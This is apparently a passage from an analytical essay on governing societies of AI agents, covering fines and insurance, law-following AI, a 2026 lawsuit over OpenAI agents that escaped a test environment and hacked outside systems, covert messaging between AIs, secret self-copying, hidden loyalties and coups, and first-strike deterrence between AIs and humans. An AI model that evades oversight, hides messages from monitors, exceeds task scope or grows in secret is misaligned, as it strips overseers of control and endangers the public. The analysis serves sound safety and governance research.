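After a judgment, the penalty has to outweigh what the agent expected to gain. Here is an invented example. Stealing a night's processor time gains an agent 100, and inspectors detect one theft in five. If the agent keeps its gain either way, a fine of F costs it F/5 on average. The theft is therefore worthwhile unless

F/5 > 100,

so the fine must exceed 500. An agent that owns only 50 can't pay it. Even if the court takes the 50 and also recovers the stolen 100, the agent loses 150 one time in five, or 30 on average, and is still 70 better off for stealing. With so little to lose, it would be deterred only if inspectors caught more than two thefts in three.

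The law could require every agent to keep slightly more than 500 in an account that it can't empty. This would deter a single agent, but copying weakens the deterrent. Suppose ten copies share one deposit of 500 and each commits one theft, for a total gain of 1,000. Inspectors have an 89% chance of catching at least one of them, but the copies can lose only the shared deposit, so their expected loss is about 450. Requiring a separate deposit for each copy would restore the deterrent, but a business that uses thousands of copies for a few minutes each would have to tie up enormous sums.

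Insurance needs less capital, because one insurer can cover many agents that are unlikely to cause harm at the same time. An insurer that covers a fine of 500 pays 100 on average for each theft, so it has reason to inspect agents and charge the dangerous ones more. If it can't tell which ones are dangerous, it will charge a thief the same as an honest agent. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. If thousands of agents run on the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

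Owner liability makes someone richer pay the damages an agent can't cover. Arbel and colleagues would limit the losses of an A-corp's owners to what they had put into it, as with shareholders now. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own, used it to hide a fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent would not deter anything. This seems too strong. An owner who can't supervise an agent's every decision can still choose a safer model, test it for longer or not use it at all, and is more likely to do so if he would have to pay for all the harm. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability, under which an owner pays even without being at fault, could discourage people from using agents unless they had a practical way to trace and insure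 the risk.

A court could also cut off an agent's computing power. This can deter an agent with no savings if it expects to achieve a great deal by continuing to run, which in the example means valuing its future operation at more than 500. The threat is much weaker if a copy elsewhere would pursue the same goal, or if the agent expects its owner to delete it soon anyway. Cutting off computing power also requires everyone who sells it to cooperate, and it can hurt bystanders. If a court switched off the hospital's agent, patients would wait longer for new drugs.

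Kolt sees three obstacles to any penalty aimed at the agent itself. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that would cost them business. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. And the agent's motives may be so unlike those of a person or a company that the threat of a penalty has no effect.

For agents with owners, liability backed by compulsory insurance looks like the most workable of these options, because courts already know how to collect from people and companies. For an agent with neither an owner nor savings, cutting off its computing power may be the only sanction. Better detection would make all of these options easier. If inspectors caught 19 thefts in 20, a fine of about 106 would be enough, though that much surveillance would bring society closer to the perfect enforcement that Kolt fears.

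### Agents that obey without a threat

If sanctions are unreliable, developers could try to build agents that obey the law without them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that advanced agents should refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to or would benefit from it. They point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has always assumed that a human agent has duties of his own. An employee who commits fraud for his employer is still liable for it himself. Replacing him with software that does whatever the employer wants would remove a safeguard the law has long relied on.

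The safeguard matters most in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), by two of the proposal's authors, argues that officials should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them public power. Automated police could then refuse an illegal order, as human officers sometimes do.

Kolt connects this with Hart's view that law depends on willing obedience as well as force. An agent that obeyed willingly might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt illustrates the difference with security researcher Bruce Schneier's thought experiment, in which someone gives an AI the world's financial data and laws and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. The AI might find loopholes that no human would notice, and the threat of punishment would not stop it because it would be breaking no rule.

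Researchers have developed tests for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations by AI agents, and Kolt reports that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. An AI model's constitution could also give the law more weight. When Kolt wrote, obeying the law was not among the absolute constraints in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, though the company's chief executive had said that the constitutions of all models could in principle share a section that overrode the rest.

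*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) develops the main objection, that training may reward the appearance of lawful behaviour. Kolt notes that current models often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that a superhuman agent might commit only violations that humans couldn't detect. Training an agent to obey the law is also no easier than training it to obey anything else. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the test environment they were supposed to stay inside. Even so, if the proposal worked, it would restrain an agent that owned nothing and didn't fear deletion, which fines could not do.

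### Who has answered for the breach?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In addition to its claims about Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June and that agents gained control of critical systems inside the company. The state says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

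OpenAI and Bonta describe the agents' part in the breach very differently. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. In his account, the decision that mattered was the human choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. A court could accept both descriptions, since an owner can be at fault for releasing something whose exact behaviour nobody chose. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

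California is suing OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company, along with 100 unnamed parties it may identify later. None of the agents is a defendant. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would pay a total of $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state's other demands could matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to the company's practices. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

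Such an order could reach future agents because they would run on OpenAI's computers, and a judge can punish the company's managers for contempt. If the grid's ownerless agent had broken into Hugging Face, California would have had no company to sue. It could have asked whoever rented out the servers to switch them off, but the agent might have had copies elsewhere.

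## Can a constitution divide power among artificial agents and keep it divided?

A judge can give orders to OpenAI because other people, from court officers to bankers, would act against the company if it disobeyed. But the operator's agent controls the grid's main switch, and nobody stronger than the agent would enforce a judge's orders against it. If a constitution forbade the agent to cut off any customer who had paid, the customers themselves would have to give it a reason to obey.

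### Robbing one group at a time

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the basic version, a ruler faces two groups and can take something from one, both or neither. Each group decides whether to resist. The ruler fails and loses power if both resist, but if only one does, the ruler keeps what it took and that group has wasted its effort.

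In this example, the operator's agent is the ruler, and the hospital's agent and the trading agent are the two groups. The numbers are invented. Each group gets 8 from a normal round of electricity supply, the operator's agent can take 3 from either group, and a group that resists loses 1. The pairs below show the results if the operator's agent takes 3 from the hospital's agent, with the hospital's agent first.

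| | Trading agent resists | Trading agent stands by |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent resists | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| Hospital's agent gives in | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

The trading agent is always better off standing by. The hospital's agent can foresee this, so it gives in and keeps 5. Robbing both at once would be riskier for the operator, because each agent would want to resist if it expected the other to. Each would have 7 if both resisted, 5 if both gave in and 4 if it resisted alone. An operator or ruler who understands this will therefore rob one group at a time.

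An agent has less reason to stand by when the dealings continue. Suppose the two agents agree to resist whenever the operator robs either of them, and an agent that stands by loses the other's help for good. The operator could then rob that agent in about half of all later rounds, and the agent would lose 1.5 per round on average. Giving up 1 now to avoid that loss is worthwhile for any agent that values each round at more than 40% of the one before. If the operator expects both agents to resist, it won't try to rob either, and neither loses anything.

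The two agents also have to agree on what counts as robbery. If the operator raises the hospital's price during a shortage, the hospital's agent may call it robbery while the trading agent considers it ordinary pricing. A constitution can settle the question in advance, for example with a rule that nobody loses supply without thirty days' notice. Limits on a ruler then become self-enforcing, because when the operator breaks the rule, each agent knows that the other has seen the same breach and expects a response.

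Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had acted against one party, the Whigs, while the Tories mostly supported the crown. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leading members of both parties united against him in 1688. The 1689 Declaration of Rights listed royal acts that were illegal, such as raising money without Parliament's consent, so both parties could recognise the next breach.

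A ruler can try to buy off one side. Bandeira (2024) starts from the problem that those who enforce a constitution are self-interested and may yield to bribes or threats of violence. In the example, the operator could take 3 from the hospital's agent every round and give 1 of it to the trading agent, which would then have 9 instead of 8. But once the two customers stopped helping each other, nothing would make the operator keep paying, and it could rob the trading agent next. An agent that looked far enough ahead would want a large payment in advance, or some reason to think the operator would never gain by robbing it.

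Weingast and Gillian Hadfield later extended this approach to law in general. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) models a society with no central enforcer, where ordinary people punish a wrongdoer by refusing to deal with him or by damaging his reputation. This works only if people punish the same acts, so they need an institution that announces what counts as a wrong. In the model, that institution can succeed only if its rules apply to everyone and have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness.

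AI agents might be good at this kind of coordination. They could all read the same text, check a public record in milliseconds and withdraw their business together. But Hadfield and Weingast point to two decades of largely failed attempts to create the rule of law in other countries by copying the institutions of stable democracies. They admit that they don't yet know how to build the rule of law where it is missing, and it would be missing in a new society of AI agents.

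Mutual defence of this kind can restrain a ruler only while no member is stronger than all the rest combined and the others can notice a breach in time to act. Human rulers have also faced the risk that their soldiers and officials will refuse orders. Powerful AI agents could undermine all three conditions.

### Checks and balances among AIs

*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, makes the optimistic case. It argues that the framers of the US Constitution gave each official only as much power as the job required and set institutions against each other, rather than trying to design an institution with the right goals. They accepted slower government in return for a lower risk of tyranny. The chapter proposes treating AI the same way. Many specialised agents with limited powers would hold each other in check, and each would support the common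 rules because it needed services from the others. Nobody would have to give a single dominant AI perfect values, and the balance would only need to last until later intelligences could improve on it.

On the power grid, one agent could forecast demand, another could set prices, and a third could open the main switch only if the other two consent, so no agent could cut off the hospital's power alone.

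Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes something closer to a defensive alliance, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Hobbes's name for the state. Human groups often band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks suggests that AIs and humans could form a similar collective and delegate power to it in exchange for protection and order. Once a selfish AI exists, he thinks this collective may be the best defence against it. He also wants engineers to build in the technical means for such cooperation from the start, because the internet's designers left security until later and others have been patching it ever since.

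Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs any rights for the next several decades, but an AI with no rights has less to lose if the Leviathan collapses, and so less reason to defend it.

He accepts that the Leviathan would be useless against an agent more powerful than all the others combined, and notes that resources often end up very unevenly distributed. Unequal growth can quickly produce such an agent. Suppose one agent has a fifth of all processors and doubles its holdings every six months, while everyone else's double every year. It starts with 20 against the others' 80, has 80 against 160 after one year, and matches them at 320 after two. The others would have to stop it before then, when it might not yet have broken any rule. A constitution could help by making growth itself a breach, for instance by forbidding any agent to control more than a quarter of the processors, but the other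 agents would still have to be willing to fight to enforce the limit.

A balance of power among AIs doesn't necessarily give humans any influence. A small group is protected when others need it to form a winning side. Suppose humans hold 10% of all power and two rival AI agents hold 45% each. Either agent can win with human help, so both have reason to treat humans well. If three agents hold 30% each instead, any two can outvote or overpower everyone else without human help, so adding a competitor leaves humans worse off.

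Hendrycks warns that helping AIs cooperate would be catastrophic if they cooperated against humans. He therefore wants the Leviathan to depend on humans, as coral and the algae inside it depend on each other. The coral provides shelter and raw materials, and the algae pass on up to 90% of the organic material they produce. But humans may have little to offer advanced AIs. Designers could make AIs need human wellbeing to function properly, though he expects that competition would eventually favour AIs that escaped this requirement. He still thinks a group of AIs with different goals might be less dangerous than one very powerful AI. That seems right as long as the AIs disagree about more than how to divide what humans own.

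### Growth that nobody sees

Checks and balances work for people partly because one person can do very little alone. An ambitious general has to recruit officers, and any of them may report him. An AI agent can recruit copies of itself, or become more capable on the processors it already has. Even if the law gave it no right to do either, the other agents would have to detect the violation before they could enforce the law. A police force can miss one burglary in a hundred and still be excellent, but if the other agents missed a single agent expanding in secret, it might keep growing until nobody could stop it.

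Secret growth is risky for the agent too. A new data centre would use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so the grid operator would probably notice it. A copy that spends months on different work may also develop different aims, and it knows its original's weaknesses. Copies that stay perfectly synchronised don't diverge in this way, but they all share any flaw an attacker finds in one of them. These difficulties might discourage an agent from making thousands of independent copies, but they would do less to stop it from quietly improving on its own hardware.

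Agents could also hide what they tell each other. The Foresight Institute's chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it not to reveal any of it, but let it talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI worked out the hidden meaning and adjusted its investment advice, while a human reader would have seen only small talk. Honest AIs might use the same ability to catch dishonest ones, if they were willing to tell humans what they found.

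The economist Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, recommends training AI agents to report rogue agents. He compares rogue agents to insurgents, who survive by hiding among a much larger population. No central monitor can watch every exchange between agents, but nearby agents can recognise suspicious behaviour, keep the evidence and report it clearly.

Chassang quotes agents' reasoning from the Hugging Face attack. One agent saw that others were getting control of the company's machines, called this "clearly unethical" and decided not to join in. Another recognised that hacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were already doing it. The attack went ahead despite the first agent's refusal, and an agent that refuses without telling anyone does nothing to alert others.

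### Officials who might refuse

In August 1991, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Coups have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing those people. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and about secret loyalties that an insider might build into a model before the army or the government adopts it. If AIs then design their own successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.

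The usurper could be a human or another AI agent. Either one, with a private copy of a model, could test an illegal order on it repeatedly, reword the order until the copy obeys, and then send that version to every machine running the same model. A general can't rehearse a coup on his own troops, because someone would report him. Identical copies may also all obey together, whereas human soldiers decide separately and a few can start a mutiny.

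If the model reliably refuses to help a usurper, the same uniformity helps the constitution, because the usurper won't find even a few machines that will take part. The proposal for law-following AI is meant to achieve this. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to ban helping with coups in the rules their models follow, to have models inspected for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the most powerful systems among several institutions.

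Buying models from several developers would help too. Suppose a city's automated police run on three models from different developers, and a usurper needs to subvert all three. If the usurper has a one-in-ten chance of subverting each model, and the models have no weakness in common, the chance of subverting all three is one in a thousand. But models trained on similar data may well share a weakness, which would make that chance higher.

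### A command that does not execute

Some orders could fail even if every official obeyed them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) sets out a research agenda for buildings and cities where AI agents from different suppliers control heating, electricity and traffic for people with conflicting interests. It defines a constitution for such agents as a set of rules that bind every agent, whoever built it. These rules govern how members may change ordinary rules, such as tariffs, and are harder to change than ordinary rules. Machinery separate from the agents enforces the constitution.

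Ghoroghi contrasts penalties, which influence an agent only to the extent that it values what the institution can take away, with physical blocks, which don't depend on what the agent values. In his design, a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model of the building, checks each command before it reaches the equipment, and commands that break a rule never take effect. On the grid, a similar check could keep a minimum supply flowing to the hospital's freezers even if the operator, the trading agent and the hospital's own agent all ordered a cut.

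The digital twin can be wrong because sensors drift and the model may leave something out. It might block a power cut that firefighters urgently need. Ghoroghi calls it an institution that people must govern in turn, and leaves open who should audit it and how people could appeal its decisions. Whoever can reprogram it also holds much of the ruler's power. The operator, the hospital and the residents could each hold one of three keys needed to change it, but they would have to resist together when somebody tried to take the other keys.

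The approach also works only where a decision has to pass through particular equipment. A block on the main switch does not prevent bribery or stop an agent from copying itself to rented servers abroad. Ghoroghi's paper is a research plan, so it has no results on how well the checks would work.

### One vote for each copy

The three keys raise the question of who counts as a member. Democracies usually give each adult one vote, and it takes about eighteen years to produce a new voter. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) points out that digital minds could reproduce far faster than humans, which would disrupt institutions that rely on slow reproduction.

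Suppose the grid's constitution gives one vote to each of 1,000 residents and each of the four agents. The night before a vote on who should lose electricity in a shortage, the trading agent starts 2,000 copies of itself. It wins with two thirds of the votes and deletes the copies the next evening. None of this breaks the rules, so whoever can rent the most processors for one night has the most voting power.

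A waiting period would make copying for votes more expensive. If a copy had to run for a year before it could vote, the trading agent would have to pay for 2,000 copies all year, but a rich enough agent might think control of the grid was worth it. A stricter rule would make all copies share their original's single vote, so copying would gain nothing. But someone would then have to tell copies from new agents, and the trading agent could retrain a copy slightly and register it as new. The rule would also leave an honest copy that had developed its own interests with a two-thousandth of a vote.

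Allocating votes by computing power would avoid the question of whether copies count as separate agents, because a thousand copies on one set of processors would have the same weight as a single agent. But the largest owners of processors would rule, as the largest shareholders do in a company, and humans with 5% of the processors would have 5% of the votes. Giving votes only to humans would also work while humans controlled the agents, but it would give the agents no lawful way to change a rule they strongly opposed.

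Two chambers, one for humans and one for AIs, look more promising for the residents. If every change in the law needed a majority in both, the trading agent couldn't outvote the residents even if it filled the agents' chamber with copies of itself. But either side could block changes that both would eventually need. Separate chambers also draw the sharp legal line between humans and AIs that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends blurring. And they protect the law only as long as the agents obey it, so the problem of enforcement remains.

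### Constitutions written by language models

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked six language models to write constitutions for a nation of AIs in a virtual world. In each session, one model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a communitarian. The characters made proposals, commented on each other's, argued, and voted on a draft that a secretary had written. Half the sessions added an authoritarian called the Hegemon, and half described a world that humans could visit. The 40 sessions each produced a constitution, with 627 clauses in total.

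To measure originality, Ricaud and Galushko compared each clause with passages from 187 national constitutions and three human-rights documents, and separately with five texts on digital rights and AI. A program turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clause's score was its average distance from the five nearest passages. Only one of the 627 clauses was extremely far from both collections. It let an agent spend at most 2% of its computing power per day on copying itself, and required approval from at least 70% of certain "resource-stewards" for any copying beyond routine maintenance.

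That clause at least addresses the problem of multiplying voters, but the limit may be looser than it sounds. If it allowed an agent's copies to increase by 2% a day, their number would double every 35 days and grow more than a thousandfold in a year. Nearly everything would then depend on the stewards. The distance measure responds to unusual vocabulary as well as new ideas, as Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge, so a high score doesn't mean a rule is good.

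Most of the other clauses adapted familiar human rights to AI. The agents were much better at declaring rights than at creating institutions to protect them. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could do it. Twenty-seven clauses required due process without naming anyone to provide it. About two fifths offered no test except that termination must not be "arbitrary". In Weingast's terms, these clauses would be of little use to agents deciding whether to resist, because one agent could call a deletion arbitrary while another called it routine.

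The drafts also did little to limit self-improvement. Of the 49 clauses about agents altering themselves, 41 made self-alteration a right and only four restricted it. Some required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the restored version.

Humans appeared in the constitutions of only 13 sessions. Even when the virtual world was open to humans, 11 of the 20 constitutions left them out. This suggests that agents won't write protections for humans unless whoever sets the task asks for them. It isn't evidence of hostility, because the instructions didn't ask for rules about humans. The debate also tested opposition only weakly, because two of the models couldn't play the Hegemon and voted for every clause, and even a determined Hegemon was one voter among six. Real agents with money or processors at stake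 might bargain much harder over the text.

### Can the enforcers survive competition?

Selfish competitors might outgrow agents that start out following a good constitution, as Millidge fears, especially if upholding the rules means turning away profitable partners. Chassang's study tests what happens to the rules under this pressure. In the study, the constitutions are short lists of principles that each agent consults before acting.

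In Chassang's simulation, 100 AI-run farms grow either hops or barley, and must trade with a farm of the other type to make beer. Each farm can see its partner's model constitution and refuse to trade. It then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms die and are replaced by offspring of the survivors, whose chances of reproducing depend on how much they invested. Each new farm inherits its parent's principles. Farms revise their principles after each round, and each has a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from recent experience alone. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions, and Chassang ran each version of the simulation ten times, with 100 rounds per run.

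All the farms in a run started with the same principles. Altruists promised at least half their beer to humans and traded with anyone. Enforcers also refused partners who didn't promise humans at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners who lacked a similar rule about whom to trade with.

The extra rule is meant to prevent a gradual collapse. In a population of simple enforcers, a lenient farm, which shares with humans but trades with anyone, loses nothing because nobody punishes it. Lenient farms can become common, and selfish farms then have plenty of partners. Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with lenient farms, so a rare lenient or selfish farm can hardly trade at all.

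Chassang proves that this protects norm enforcers against small invasions, but only small ones. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and a fraction u of the population is selfish. Each type can trade only with its own kind. A selfish farm invests all its beer, so its expected investment is proportional to u, while a norm enforcer's is proportional to (1 − u)/2. Selfish farms grow faster whenever

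u > (1 − u)/2,

which means whenever they make up more than a third of the population. Norm enforcers need a majority of more than two thirds to keep growing. Since chance changes keep happening, the population will sooner or later cross that line, and it crosses back far less often. With ten farms and very rare changes, equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that norm enforcers would dominate only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

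He therefore designed pragmatic norm enforcers, which relax their standards when they are losing. In the simulation, they gave humans at least half their beer when their partner also promised to share, and 30% when it did not. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had given humans an average of more than 40% of their beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they accepted any partner that gave humans something.

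| Starting principles | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades that there was much less beer to share. The pragmatic version did best on both measures, though with ten runs each, its lead in total beer was only borderline statistically significant. None of the four versions kept to its original standard. In the first three, the share going to humans had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds, and it declined under pragmatic enforcement too. On most farms the change was gradual, as promises to humans grew weaker, acquired conditions or were replaced by notes about which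 seeds to plant.

The pragmatic rule resembles an emergency clause in a political constitution and has a similar weakness. An agent that wanted the restrictions lifted could try to push the average below 40% or forge the figure. Still, a rule that allows exceptions may survive longer than one whose supporters all go out of business. But it would protect humans least when selfish agents were most common.

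The farms are much simpler than the agents on the grid. The farms can't steal, lie about their principles or attack each other, and Chassang deliberately made them die and change faster. Developers could also restore a real agent's original principles, whereas humans have no control over the simulation after it starts. Chassang sees a partial parallel in the Hugging Face attack, where ideas spread instead of whole agents. One agent posted its mistaken theory of how the test was scored, and agents that arrived later accepted it.

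Chassang adds that agents can discipline each other in this way only while production remains spread among many of them. A farm that grew both hops and barley could brew its own beer, so others couldn't discipline it by refusing to trade.

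## What changes when each party can destroy the others?

Parties are in mutual existential vulnerability when each could destroy the others or end their ability to pursue their goals. Chassang's farms can punish a selfish farm by refusing to trade with it, because they survive its selfishness. If an agent wiped out all its rivals in one attack, none would remain to boycott it. Hobbes and Hart both saw vulnerability as a reason for people to accept law, but the killings and thefts they had in mind leave a society that can respond.

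### Agreements too large to enforce

Most legal remedies come after a wrong. A buyer whose goods never arrive can sue the seller for compensation. A murder victim can't sue, but relatives, police and judges are still alive to punish the killer, which warns other potential offenders.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would not be credible, even if both sides were sincere and the courts were fair. If an AI broke it by permanently disempowering humanity, no court would still be working, and there might be no human left to sue. If humans broke it, they would have destroyed the only party with a reason to sue. Requiring each side to put down a deposit wouldn't help, because the winner could take its own deposit back.

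They recommend many small contracts instead. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends all dealings, while a completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the attack would have brought. A court can enforce each trade because a breach leaves the court and both parties intact. But this total does not discount future trades, and it assumes each side expects the other to keep trading. In the same model, an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too.

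### The fear of a surprise attack

Schelling described this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be content if the burglar left. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he suspects the householder thinks so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. As with Fearon's gunslingers, the danger exists even if neither side is growing stronger relative to the other.

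The trading agent and the hospital's agent could be in the same position. These are invented payoffs for the trading agent, and the hospital's agent has matching ones:

| | Hospital's agent keeps the peace | Hospital's agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agent keeps the peace | 10 | 0 |
| Trading agent attacks | 6 | 2 |

As in Goldstein's assurance game, each agent does best by matching the other. Let q be the chance, in the trading agent's estimate, that the hospital's agent will attack. Keeping the peace is better on average whenever

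10(1 − q) > 6(1 − q) + 2q,

which means whenever q is below two thirds. Now let surprise attacks become more effective, so that an agent attacking a peaceful rival gets 9 instead of 6. Mutual peace is still the best outcome for both, but the limit falls to one third. Neither agent has become more hostile, yet a much smaller suspicion is now enough to start a war.

Each side's fear of the other can also make an attack more likely. Suppose the trading agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the hospital's agent wants a war, which alone is below the one-third limit. But it also thinks that, if the hospital's agent doesn't want a war, there is a 25% chance it will attack out of fear. The total chance of an attack is then 20% + 80% × 25% = 40%, which is above the limit, so the trading agent strikes first. If a lone attacker still got only 6, the limit would be well above 40% and the peace would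 hold.

Nuclear strategists therefore care about what a party can still do after an attack. A party has first-strike ability if it can attack a rival and leave it unable to hit back. It has second-strike ability if it can hit back after being attacked. They call relations stable when neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. If both agents had a perfectly secure second strike, any war would leave each with 2, whoever started it. Keeping the peace would then be worth 10(1 − q) + 2q, which is more than 2 unless an attack is certain, so neither agent would gain by striking first.

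Oddly, as Schelling pointed out, protecting weapons may do more for peace than protecting people. A missile submarine that no enemy can find is reassuring because its owner can safely wait instead of striking first. But if a country had a perfect shield over its cities, its rivals would be alarmed, since it could attack without fearing retaliation. An agent on the grid could also safely wait if it kept one well-protected backup able to retaliate.

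It is hard to be sure of that ability when it depends on software. A navy can usually tell whether its submarines are still there, but an agent's retaliation program may contain a change that a rival made months ago. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. They also think humans and AI could end up in the position Schelling described, with humans afraid that AI was gaining an advantage and AI expecting humans to shut it down. Each might then have reason to strike first even though both preferred to cooperate.

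### Ten agents instead of two

Dividing power among many agents makes it harder for one to dominate, but when any agent can destroy everybody, each additional agent is also another possible source of disaster. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying all the others and humanity, whether through malice, fear or a mistake, and that these chances are independent. With n agents, the chance that everyone survives a century is

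0.999^(100n).

For two agents this is about 82%, and for ten it is about 37%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the true risk could be lower or higher than it implies. Ten agents built on the same model might share a dangerous flaw. If they could only fail together, the total yearly risk would be 0.1%, and the chance of surviving the century would be about 90% however many agents there were. But if the danger comes from agents fearing each other, the number of pairs matters more than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if each pair had a 0.1% yearly chance of a fatal war, ten agents would have about a 1% chance of lasting a century, compared with about 90% for two. Neither calculation includes the possibility that some agents would lower the risk by detecting other agents' plots.

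The yearly chance could also fall over time. If it started at 0.1% for each of ten agents and halved every decade, everyone's chance of surviving the century would be about 82%, the same as with two agents whose yearly chance stayed at 0.1% each. Rendall and colleagues claim that nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, which is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. But if the risk keeps halving every decade, the total risk has a limit, and a thousand years would be hardly more dangerous than the first hundred. So a balance of terror might be tolerable as a temporary arrangement, provided the parties use the time to make it safer.

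### When only one side can survive

Humans and AIs would probably not be equally vulnerable. An engineered disease could kill people everywhere while the servers that AIs run on kept working. Humanity has no backup, but an AI with hidden backups might survive an attack on every data centre humans know about.

Such backups would give the AI less to fear from a human attack, and so less reason to strike first. Humans would also gain less from attacking, because they could never be sure they had found every copy. But the AI would have less to fear from human retaliation too. If attacking peaceful humans were worth 11 to the AI and peace only 10, it would attack even if it didn't fear them, so reassurance couldn't help. Backups also can't discourage humans from attacking if humans don't know about them.

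Salib and Goldstein suggest that an off-switch that only sometimes worked might make attacking risky enough to deter an AI. In the invented game with a surprise payoff of 9, if humans had a 50% chance of shutting the AI down after it attacked, leaving it with nothing, its average gain from a surprise attack would be 4.5. It would then strike first only if it put the chance of a human attack above about 73%, up from one third. But humans could also use the switch when the AI had done nothing, which makes the switch a first-strike weapon. The AI would have more reason to fear them, so q, its estimate of the chance that they attack, could rise along with the threshold.

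Salib and Goldstein also suggest a dead hand, a system that would automatically cripple production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. The name comes from a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles even after the country's leaders were dead. Salib and Goldstein think losing these chips might hurt an AI badly and humans only modestly, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. Humans would lose more if AI agents did nearly all the useful work. A dead hand is less threatening than an ordinary off-switch because it acts only after an attack, but it has to recognise an attack correctly. A false alarm could wreck the chip industry in peacetime, and the system might not deter an AI that had stockpiled chips.

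### What nuclear treaties can teach

Nuclear rivals have made major agreements without a court to enforce them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their missile defences, so that neither could hope to strike first and then block the other's retaliation. Later treaties capped warheads and launchers and let each side inspect the other's bases. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, the United States had no court to turn to and responded by withholding data of its own.

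Arms control agreements divide the promise not to destroy each other into smaller promises that each side can check. Early detection matters more here than a strong court, because a state that finds the other side has a few extra launchers still has time to build its own or renegotiate.

AI is harder to check than missile silos, which satellites can count. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted this way and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two data centres that look identical from above may hold very different agents, and the agents in one may improve without new hardware. AI could help monitor arms control agreements, but both sides would have to trust it first.

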